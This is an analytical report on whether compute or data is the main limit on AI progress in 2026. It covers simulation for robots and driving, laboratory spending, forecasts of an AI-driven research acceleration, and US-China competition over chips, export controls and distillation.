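For cars, the main attraction of simulation is that it can produce rare events. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, and adapted it to generate camera images and lidar data, which measures distance with lasers. Engineers can replay a recorded drive with the car making a different decision, or add a tornado or an elephant to the scene. By February 2026, Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver, and its software had driven billions more in simulation. Waymo says the new model will help it expand safely to more places, but reports no measurement of how the generated scenes affect driving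 on real roads. The accuracy of these scenes is also difficult to check, because there are few real lidar recordings of events such as tornadoes to compare them with.

### Where compute is now the main limit

The argument that compute limits progress more than data does is strongest for walking, balance and moving rigid objects. Engineers know the robot's body well, the contacts are fairly simple, and the robot can learn the right movements from a planner or a reward instead of a human demonstrator. MolmoBot's developers could generate more training data without recording more on a real robot, but they would need varied simulated objects and rooms as well as more compute.

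In driving, whether simulation can replace real-world data depends on the task. Human demonstrations are no longer the main limit on choosing a path once software knows where everything is. In one experiment, 30 hours of demonstrations helped no more than 30 minutes. Compute was hardly scarce in that experiment either, and more varied road scenes brought large gains. Software still needs recordings from real roads to recognize objects from cameras and lidar, and to predict how people will react in unusual situations.

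Data remains the main limit for tasks that depend on friction, touch or soft materials. In the best cases, simulation and world models cut the real data needed for a new task to a few demonstrations, but several hundred is still common. The most capable general robot models start from hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded data.

General AI models may eventually reduce the need for real-world data. 易 reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 74.8% of tasks in a simulated robot test, more than several specialized robot models did, and that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% in another, up from 27.6% for the previous version. But GPT-6 Astra took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action, which is far too slow for tasks such as catching a slipping cup.

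## Which input limits AI progress now, and which will next?

Data is often a tighter limit on AI progress than compute, even though leading AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on compute and, according to Transformer, only billions on outside data. In late 2026, compute is the main limit on progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check a model's work. Data is the main limit in professional work that only experts can judge, and in robots that handle soft or slippery objects. In general pretraining, compute and data limit progress about equally.

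### What laboratories buy

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows that compute and infrastructure cost it $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, compared with revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Most of the compute went to research and development (R&D). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third went to serving customers.

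R&D World puts Anthropic's total R&D spending in those six months at $9.74 billion. The compute that didn't serve customers cost at least $6 billion. If all of it went to R&D, at most $3.8 billion was left for researchers' pay, outside data and everything else in R&D, so Anthropic spent less than half as much on outside data as on compute, and probably far less.

Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The figures are in millions of dollars, and those for Anthropic come from press reports.

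| Cost | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, first nine months | Z.ai, first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | | 86 | 48 |

Licensed text, expert demonstrations and purchased environments would fall under "everything else", together with costs such as marketing. Z.ai therefore spent at most about a quarter as much on outside data as on R&D compute. None of these accounts gives separate figures for the three kinds of data.

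Data suppliers' revenues suggest a similar gap. Forethought cites reports of about $2 billion a year for Mercor, a marketplace for qualified experts, and about $1 billion for its competitor Surge AI. These figures overstate what laboratories pay for expert work, because they include the suppliers' margins, routine labelling and sales to other customers. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

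Anthropic's compute spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has been growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI (Josh You, Epoch AI, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute in the coming years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### Why the larger bill may not mark the tighter limit

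A company that could buy any amount of compute or data would shift money between them until an extra dollar on either brought the same improvement. If performance were proportional to compute^0.9 × data^0.1, the company would spend nine times as much on compute as on data, but neither would limit progress more than the other. Spending shares mostly reflect how much of each input the work requires.

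An input limits progress when a company wants more of it than it can get at the going price. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that this happens with training environments. His company builds environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing the tasks takes specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few good ones to hire. McIntyre said that companies that try to expand too fast "just produce slop." An AI company may therefore spend little on data because there is little good data to buy. McIntyre sells these environments, so he has an interest in saying they are hard to make.

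Compute can be scarcer for one laboratory than for another. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX, which now owns the developer of Grok, rents some of its data-center capacity to Anthropic and Google. At the going price, Anthropic wanted more compute than it had, and SpaceX was willing to give some up.

In 2025, ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* estimated that human data cost more than the extra compute that post-training requires. It concluded that human data would become the main limit if the trend continued. This comparison can mislead because it leaves out other compute costs, and it may no longer hold because laboratories have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning.

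Finally, some of the compute bill is itself spending on data, because laboratories use compute to generate training text and to run environments.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The training run that produces a released model takes a small part of a laboratory's compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the estimated cost of these final runs with total R&D compute spending at three companies.

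| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. These are shares of spending, and final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the computation. The OpenAI estimate depends on press reports, but it is consistent with the audited accounts in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, which show total R&D spending of $7.81 billion for 2024.

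The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, data generation, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu could not separate these uses.

Serving users takes a large and changing share of compute. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute spending, according to press reports that Epoch AI used. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users.

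The published figures for the share of compute spent on generating data have no traceable source. Lambda's *We're entering the age of large-scale synthetic data* puts it at 20% to 30% of OpenAI's compute budget, citing only unnamed "estimates". Lambda rents out compute for generating data, so it benefits if customers believe the number. Transformer gives about 20% for AI companies generally and calls it a guess.

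The claim looks high against OpenAI's own accounts, though not impossible. OpenAI's compute cost nearly $7 billion in 2024, so 20% to 30% would be $1.4 billion to $2 billion, or about three to four times the cost of its final training runs. If R&D took half of all compute, as it did in 2025, that share would be 40% to 60% of R&D compute. Rewriting web pages takes much less. Even when the rewriter is as large as the model being trained and produces half the text, writing adds only a sixth to training compute, or a third if reading the original pages is included. The claim is more believable if it also covers models' attempts during reinforcement learning, or long worked solutions that mostly fail a check.

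### Three forecasts

In their revised 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI expected developers to run out of new public text but did not expect progress to stop. They suggested that synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data, and more efficient training could keep it going. Results from reinforcement learning have since supported this for tasks whose answers can be checked. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, where the gains from rewriting a fixed body of text leveled off in experiments.

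In a 2026 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, predicted that people will write a shrinking share of training data and that models will generate most of it, starting from facts and examples known to be right. "Data is now limited by compute", he said. He also expects AI agents to produce useful experience as they work, which developers will select and feed back into pretraining. In his view, intelligence would then grow with compute alone.

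To support this, Huang said that most of what people learn from each other is also synthetic, because somebody created it rather than nature. But people also observe the world and test their ideas against it, and a model that only rewrites documents does neither. The experience of working agents could add more, but it depends on compute and on users bringing them real tasks.

Huang gave no measurements to support his forecast, and Nvidia sells most of the chips that laboratories would need if he is right. Nvidia pretrained its November 2026 robot model on more than 400,000 hours of recordings, which suggests that the forecast does not yet apply to robots.

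In an essay with a more detailed forecast, Forethought judges that shortages of good data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, though other methods, such as reinforcement learning, kept overall progress going in 2025. Forethought does not present this as a measured result. Most of the essay is about what happens once AI systems can do AI research.

### Forethought's case for delay

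Forethought divides future progress into three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up until AI can match human researchers at improving AI. The second is a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software while the amount of compute stays roughly constant. In the third, AI learns to do most other work. The essay's conclusions for each phase are:

| Phase | Quantity of data | Quality | Coverage |
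|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces gains from pretraining | Already reduces gains from pretraining | Developers may need data for many research tasks if reinforcement learning transfers poorly |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not a significant limit | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | Human writing becomes less useful as AI invents new techniques |
| Use across the economy | No long delay expected in competitive industries | No long delay expected | AI will need data on each job, but only about as much as a person would |

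The amount of data matters little in the second phase because software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same data across experiments, so running more experiments doesn't require more data.

The argument about quality depends on what Forethought calls the "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Most improvements so far have moved training data closer to this ceiling by filtering out bad pages and having experts record good solutions. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models. Once AI models exceed the best human work, people can't supply better examples, so AI will have to make them by thinking for longer or by setting hard problems whose answers it can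 check.

Forethought expects this to work but to take more effort. It also notes that data in many fields has already been approaching the ceiling. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect may be small.

The argument about coverage is that AI would lack training data on techniques it had just invented. Today's models can work with the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, because they trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. AI could write a paper about a new technique, but current models learn too slowly for one paper to be enough. They train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. AI systems that match human researchers on familiar methods could therefore fall behind them again on methods that AI invents. To prevent this, AI would have to write a large and varied set of examples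 of each new technique, or become able to learn from less data. Forethought calls this burden the "paradigm tax".

Experiments on synthetic text give a rough idea of how much compute it takes to write training data. EntiGraph used 455 million tokens to teach a model much of the content of 265 articles and books. A 100-billion-parameter model could write that many tokens with about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, around a millionth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Explaining a new technique in writing would therefore take little compute. Learning when the technique works and how it fails could take much more, because that requires running experiments.

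Forethought expects these problems to delay an intelligence explosion but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose it would take 4 months to go from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and 1 month to go from there to superintelligence. If the lack of human data makes each step take 50% longer, the steps take 6 months and 1.5 months, so the second is still four times as fast as the first. Forethought would be surprised if the two problems together more than doubled the total time.

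In the third phase, AI would learn ordinary jobs from recordings. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, the recordings would contain more than 300 years of experience. Companies might refuse to share such data because it is the source of their advantage over competitors. Forethought answers that AI companies could pay a very high price, or train a separate model that only the company supplying the data can use.

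Forethought also describes how a market for this data could fail. Suppose three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, and the third company gets $4 of that because its knowledge is now scarce. When all three sell, at least one gets $3 or less, so that company would earn more by not selling. Forethought is unsure how realistic this is, but guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

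### Where the argument is weakest

The conclusion about acceleration assumes that losing human data slows every step by the same factor. Suppose instead that the handicap grows by a factor g at each step, and that each step would otherwise take a fraction q of the time of the one before. Progress keeps accelerating only if:

g × q < 1

In Forethought's example, q is 0.25, so the handicap would have to quadruple at every step to stop the acceleration. But if each step would be only 10% shorter than the last, q is 0.9, and a handicap that grows by 12% a step is enough. The handicap might well grow, since answers become harder to check as problems get harder. The conclusion is therefore much safer if progress would otherwise accelerate sharply.

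Forethought also admits that better data may account for much of the measured progress in training efficiency. If so, forecasts that attribute all of this progress to better algorithms already assume a steady supply of better data. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes experiments to separate the effects of data and algorithms.

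The most important assumption is that AI will learn from as little data as people do, because the forecast for the wider economy depends on it. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but not that researchers can reach it soon. The largest data saving Kim and colleagues measured was 3.75-fold, and it took thousands of times the usual compute, while the gap between language models and people is at least 100,000-fold. This comparison is rough, because people also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, and are born with brains shaped by evolution.

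Forethought lists four ways to close it: better training algorithms, learning from material supplied during use, synthetic data, and entirely new approaches. It is unsure about better algorithms because nobody knows how much the data efficiency of language model training has improved over time. It is more hopeful about learning during use, but thinks that models would probably have to reason in an internal code instead of words.

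A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that the argument for an intelligence explosion may be circular. Good researchers constantly adjust their judgment as a field changes, often from very few examples. If AI needs that ability before its research can accelerate, the intelligence explosion can't be what produces it. Forethought replied that AI could match human researchers before it has that ability, by working faster and in far greater numbers, with a lot of checking to cover its weaknesses. Neither side has direct evidence.

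Even a very efficient learning algorithm needs data. Forethought argues that learning algorithms transfer well between fields, noting that the Transformer architecture, designed for text, also works for images, sound and robot control. But each of those uses still required data from its own field. The publication Transformer cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars, in which progress took decades because safety limited how quickly developers could test each version. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects models to need "mind-stretching amounts" of expert examples in every field.

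Compute may stop an intelligence explosion even if data doesn't. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections, since better algorithms may depend on large experiments. A summary of the forum post on experiments reports that accounting for this dependence cuts the estimated returns to research to about a third, too low for progress to accelerate. The newer essay also accepts that compute could prevent acceleration, because some improvements work well only in larger training runs. Its title is only about data, so readers could easily mistake it for a broader prediction.

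### What limits each field

| Field | Main limit in late 2026 | Likely next limit |
|---|---|---|
| General pretraining at the largest scale | Good text and compute, about equally | Good text |
| Mathematics and programming with automatic checks | Compute | Compute, and tasks that are hard enough |
| Professional work that needs expert judgment | Expert examples and reliable grading | The same, unless skills transfer better |
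| AI research | Compute for experiments | Compute, and examples of good research judgment |
| Robots that walk or move rigid objects | Compute and varied simulated scenes | Varied scenes |
| Robots that handle soft or slippery objects | Real recordings | Real recordings |
| Driving | Varied recordings from real roads | Recordings of rare events |

Which input limits progress is least certain for pretraining. At Chinchilla's ratio, a run as large as Grok 4's needs about 41 trillion tokens, and the 60 to 100 trillion tokens of distinct, usable public text are still enough for that. A run with two to six times as much compute would need all of it. The best text runs short sooner, and Tramel notes that mixture-of-experts models, now standard among leading developers, overfit more easily, which makes repeated text less useful. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch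 AI, while the industry kept building data centers. A shortage of good text may have been one reason, but OpenAI may instead have found better uses for the compute.

In fields where answers can be checked, developers can turn compute into useful data fairly directly. Lambda's researchers used a physics simulator to generate questions with known answers about pulleys, ramps and charged particles. Training on these questions alone raised models' scores on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad by 5 to 10 percentage points. Nobody can write such a simulator for legal advice. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, skills transfer only some of the time and each further task costs more to solve, so success in mathematics may not greatly reduce the need for experts elsewhere.

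Several observations would change these verdicts:

- **Generated text that keeps working at scale.** If a model with hundreds of billions of parameters kept improving on rewrites of a fixed collection, well past the point where repetition stopped helping, compute would be the main limit on pretraining. The rewriter would have to learn from the same collection.
- **Broad transfer from checkable tasks.** If training only on mathematics and programming steadily improved legal, financial and scientific work, laboratories would need far fewer expert examples.
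- **A large gain in data efficiency.** A leading model that matched its predecessor with a hundredth of the text would make Forethought's forecast much more believable.
- **Rising prices for expert work.** If laboratories kept paying more per environment or demonstration while compute got cheaper, data would be the tighter limit in more fields than the table suggests.
- **A shortage of chips or power.** The leading laboratories together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they can still expand by outbidding other users. Once they have taken most of it, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips and utilities can supply power. Huang called power "a concern" but said that chip supply did not worry him.

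## What would a shift toward compute mean for competition between nations?

In September 2018, the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee told a forum that if data were the oil of the AI era, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, 2018, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*). Where compute can generate the data, the country with the most chips has the advantage, and the United States has several times as much AI compute as China.

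### The case for a Chinese data advantage

Stanford Engineering reported Lee saying that the last major breakthrough in AI research, deep learning, was already nine years old and that young engineers could apply it without much help from top scientists. Without new breakthroughs, he argued, the United States would struggle to keep its lead. Data would then decide the outcome, and China had a huge population that used mobile apps and payments far more than Americans did.

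Language models weakened this argument because they learn mostly from public text, which Chinese and American developers can both collect. Developers in the two countries have disclosed training sets of similar size. Payment records can help a company recommend products, but they contain little of what a general language model needs to learn.

Total volume was a poor measure of advantage in other fields too. CSET's *Messier than Oil*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a country gains an advantage in a particular application when it is first to have suitable data stored, cleaned and labelled. Chinese shopping records would do little for a military drone. A report by the think tank MacroPolo identified five things that make data valuable and found that China led on some but trailed the United States on others, according to the South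 China Morning Post's *Think China’s data is an unbeatable AI advantage?*

Lee's argument is stronger for robots that handle soft or slippery objects, because developers still need recordings of people and machines at work. A country with many factories and workers willing to wear cameras could collect those recordings more cheaply. But that advantage would come from organizing the recording, because a robot can't learn to fold a shirt from data on clicks and payments.

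### Hwang's strategy for democracies

Hwang (2020), in *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*, accepted that authoritarian states had an advantage in data but argued that democracies could make it matter less. He thought the advantage came from how easily a state could get data, not from how much data existed. The Chinese company SenseTime, for example, got large numbers of face images by working with the government on surveillance. American companies such as Google and Facebook held enormous amounts of data, but privacy law and private ownership kept the government from freely taking it.

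Hwang worried that democracies would weaken privacy protections to keep up. He proposed that they instead fund research on simulation, self-play and learning from few examples. He expected companies to neglect this work because the largest ones already had plenty of data. That forecast was too pessimistic, since AI companies now spend heavily on reinforcement learning and synthetic text.

The strategy favours democracies only if authoritarian states can gather data more easily than democracies can, compute can replace that data, and democracies have more compute.

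The first is true of surveillance data, but it matters much less for public text or for worked solutions that a company can pay experts to write. Chinese companies have also faced more legal limits since 2021, when China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect. The law restricts what they may collect, although it leaves state agencies broad exceptions.

The second is true only in some fields, as Hwang recognized when he predicted only "narrow parity". Later results fit his prediction. Compute replaces human examples best in games, mathematics and programming, where having many phone users never helped much. It is much worse at replacing records of how crowds move or what people buy, which authoritarian states can collect most easily. A shift toward compute therefore gives the United States a new advantage without removing much of China's old one.

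Hwang warned that simulation and self-play increase the need for compute, so democratic governments would have to make it affordable for universities and companies. The United States now has a large lead in compute, unlike most other democracies.

### Who has the compute

Estimates of the American lead over China in AI compute range from about 3:1 to 9:1, depending partly on what they count. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counted chips designed for AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compared the performance of known AI supercomputers. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where new AI compute had gone since 2022, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The highest ratio comes from Parrack's Forethought essay *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026).

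| Source | What it measures | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Accelerators, projected for the end of 2025 | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of known AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 to 1 |
| Epoch AI, reported by 何 | Compute acquired from 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | 10% | 7 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI compute, October 2026 | not given | not given | 9 to 1 |

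Counting chips understates the compute gap between the United States and China because China's chips are slower on average. Epoch AI estimates that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of their total computing power. The gap also seems to be widening, since 78% of the new compute in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

Smuggling makes China's total compute hard to estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. An H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median implies a total of about 2 million, and varying only the smuggled part gives a range of 1.6 to 2.9 million. CSIS left out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use in foreign data centers.

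*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports official data putting China's AI computing capacity at 788 exaFLOPS in June 2025, where one exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaFLOPS by the end of that year. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the same precision, so IDC's figure is equivalent to about 1 million H100s, not far below the 1.3 million that Epoch AI's figures imply without smuggling. IDC also forecast 2,782 exaFLOPS by 2028, which is growth of about 39% a year, while Anthropic's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year.

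National totals of compute may matter less than how much a country can gather in one place. CSIS argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips, and could perhaps expand them to several hundred thousand. The largest American training clusters at the time had about 100,000. CSIS expected this approach to fail by about 2030, when training one leading model might take millions of chips.

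China could narrow the gap considerably by pooling its chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI compute. That is an average of at least 13% each, compared with about 10% for all of China. If China gave one laboratory all its chips, that laboratory would have about three quarters as much compute as the average for these companies. But China would have to take those chips away from every other use, including serving customers.

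A shift toward generated data makes it less important to have chips in one place. Training one large model requires its chips to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer to keep them close together. Developers can spread data generation across many sites, because each web page can be rewritten, or each mathematics problem attempted, independently of the others. Generation also depends heavily on memory speed, so a chip with slow arithmetic but fast memory does better at it than its rated speed suggests. Both differences help China, whose chips are slower and more scattered.

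### How chip controls limit data

In 2018, Hwang predicted that countries competing over AI would largely compete over the supply of chips. Research papers and software spread easily, but a few companies make advanced chips in large, fixed factories, so governments can control the supply. The United States had already restricted processor sales to several Chinese supercomputing sites in 2015.

The same chips train models, write synthetic text and run the attempts in reinforcement learning, so export controls limit all three. Chinese companies could still legally rent large numbers of American chips in other countries until a US rule restricted this on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying American chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a licence if the center provides companies from China and other embargoed countries with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according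 to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). For Nvidia's newer B200, the threshold is about 330 chips.

The threshold is low for pretraining but fairly high for some kinds of data generation. The table shows how long 750 H100s would take to complete three jobs discussed earlier. It assumes that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed in training and 10% in generation.

| Job | Compute | Time on 750 H100s |
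|---|---|---|
| Writing 16.5 trillion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 17 days |
| The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero | 100,000 GPU-hours | 6 days |
| A large pretraining run | 10^26 FLOP | 11 years |

A developer limited to this much compute could still rewrite a large part of the web, or repeat DeepSeek's reinforcement learning from early 2025, but it couldn't pretrain a leading model. It is also becoming less able to match leading laboratories' reinforcement learning as they expand it. The controls therefore matter most for hard tasks, where a model needs thousands of attempts to produce one good example.

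Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, is especially exposed to losing access to overseas compute. KIberblick cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot lost all access to compute overseas, people familiar with the company expect the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). With that delay, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027.

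Moving from a release every six months to one every twelve raises the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six. Moonshot would therefore fall a further three months behind on average, even if each new model were still as close to the best American one at release. The forecast of slower releases comes from anonymous sources and assumes the complete loss of foreign compute, which may not happen. Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

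Its rival Z.ai depends less on foreign data centers because it has begun operating its own with Chinese chips. Even so, a person familiar with the matter told reporters that the new rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

The rule could also increase the supply available to American companies. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia are approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, though the rule may not be the cause.

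### Training on a rival's outputs

Export controls cannot fully prevent China from benefiting from American compute. Through distillation, a Chinese laboratory can train its own model on an American model's answers without having the compute needed to build and run that American model.

Distillation could save the most compute on hard problems. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. That is over four times the number of attempts R1-Zero made during its reinforcement learning. Suppose a laboratory instead had to generate 23 million correct answers with its own 100-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 tokens per attempt. If 10% of attempts succeeded, this would take about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If only one in a thousand succeeded, it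 would take about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or half the compute of a large pretraining run.

These figures illustrate the stakes, but they aren't an estimate of what Moonshot gained. The 23 million exchanges may include short or useless answers, and the count doesn't measure how hard the questions were.

Distillation can also reduce the compute a laboratory needs for its own training. If examples from a stronger model raise a student model's success rate on a type of problem from 0.1% to 10%, the student needs a hundredth as much compute to generate each correct answer. The student can then continue with reinforcement learning and may eventually surpass its teacher on tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

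The American government made the most serious allegations in July 2026, days after Kimi K3 attracted wide attention. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote on X that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 through "large scale distillation against US models". He also accused Moonshot of buying servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese companies may not buy, and of using other servers in Thailand. According to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), he said that legitimate distillation is fair but that covert copying is theft.

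Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment on the post, but Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed with Kratsios. In September, OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. American laboratories have also accused Z.ai of distillation. All these claims come from competitors or from a government that wants to limit Chinese AI, and the companies hold most of the evidence.

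The best evidence that distillation matters is that two companies reportedly slowed down when it became harder. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026, but delayed it. A person familiar with the company said better safeguards against distillation were partly to blame. A person familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters, which reported the story.

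If these accounts are accurate, distillation was saving both companies a meaningful amount of time. We can't tell from them how much of the models' ability came from distillation. Z.ai's delay had other causes, and a large new model could be late for ordinary technical reasons. Moonshot's switch suggests that one company's safeguards have a limited effect when another company offers a model of similar quality.

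Governments have found compute easier to restrict than distillation. In May 2026, a US memo reaffirmed the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese companies, and the November rule extended controls to rented compute. Neither measure stops the text used for distillation from crossing a border. The companies that own the models have had to do most of the work of preventing distillation.

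### Why Chinese models remain close

America's lead over China in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang estimated in November 2026 that American models were six to nine months ahead and that the US had about seven times as much compute. In *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, Yu (2026) writes that Kimi K3 drew attention for approaching the best American systems despite Moonshot's limited resources.

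A sevenfold lead in compute may not be worth much time. With compute for leading language models growing fivefold a year, training runs grow sevenfold in about 14 months:

ln 7 / ln 5 ≈ 1.2 years

If a model's ability depended only on the size of its training run, and each country's largest run were proportional to its total compute, Chinese models would trail by about 14 months. The observed gap is about half that.

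Several things could explain the difference. American companies use much of their compute to serve customers, and they divide the rest among competing laboratories. Through distillation and rented foreign chips, Chinese developers have benefited from American compute that China's own total doesn't include. Chinese researchers have also found efficient methods. On 23 November 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion.

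Efficient algorithms help a country with less compute reach a given level of ability sooner. But they spread quickly once researchers publish them, and a company with seven times the compute can use them too. So efficiency alone keeps China close but doesn't put it ahead.

Compute may become more valuable as AI systems take over research. Parrack argues that more compute would let the United States run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. If so, today's gap of six to nine months could widen even if the ratio of compute stayed the same. Parrack also considers the objection, similar to CSIS's argument, that China might pool its compute while American companies keep competing with each other.

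China has been trying to reduce its dependence on American chips for years. A 2017 government plan for AI listed a lack of high-end chips as one reason the country was behind. By 2022, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips with older equipment, which experts had thought impossible. That year the government also launched a network to pool computing power across the country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute after Nvidia paused its official exports. The comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, and their real performance may be lower.

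Chinese policy also treats data as an economic resource. In 2023, the government set up a National Data Administration to promote the sharing and use of data held by companies and public bodies. This could help most with tasks where compute cannot yet replace data, such as learning from medical records or factory recordings. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limited resources and government priorities have led Chinese developers to pursue goals besides building the most capable model. In those areas, access to data may matter more than the largest clusters.

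American advocates of a compute lead want to use it before China catches up. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. Anthropic has made a similar case for protecting the lead, though it would benefit from weaker Chinese competition. The lead depends on Taiwan, where companies package nearly all advanced AI chips.

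### Countries with little compute

Countries other than the United States and China together received about 18% of the AI compute added between 2022 and June 2026, according to Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), which summarizes an essay by the Cornell researcher Aditya Vashistha. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a University of Oxford analysis that found data centers suitable for advanced AI in only 32 countries.

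CNAS's *Vassals vs. Rivals* (2023) recounts Lee's 2018 prediction that some countries would have to become "a vassal state to the U.S. or China", handing over their data in return for help. A shift toward compute would leave these countries with even less bargaining power, because a country can't trade its data for access to AI if the other side can generate equally useful data.

A country with data but little compute would keep some bargaining power because it has information that nobody can generate, such as records of local diseases, crops and courts. Developers need those records if they want their models to work well there, even when they don't need the country for the quantity of its data.

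They can also use data that others have paid to produce. Copying a synthetic dataset costs almost nothing, and companies such as Nvidia release theirs publicly. A university with a modest cluster can train on trillions of tokens that it could not have generated itself. But it has to accept the original developer's choice of subjects and languages, as well as the errors in the data.

### Languages with little text

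Smaller languages have too little training text, and building a local data center would not fix that. Suppose a language has 100 million tokens of usable text. Under the 2023 repetition formula, repeating that text in training is worth at most 1.6 billion fresh tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with only 80 million parameters. In practice, developers train one model on many languages, so the model can apply much of what it learns from English or Chinese to the smaller language.

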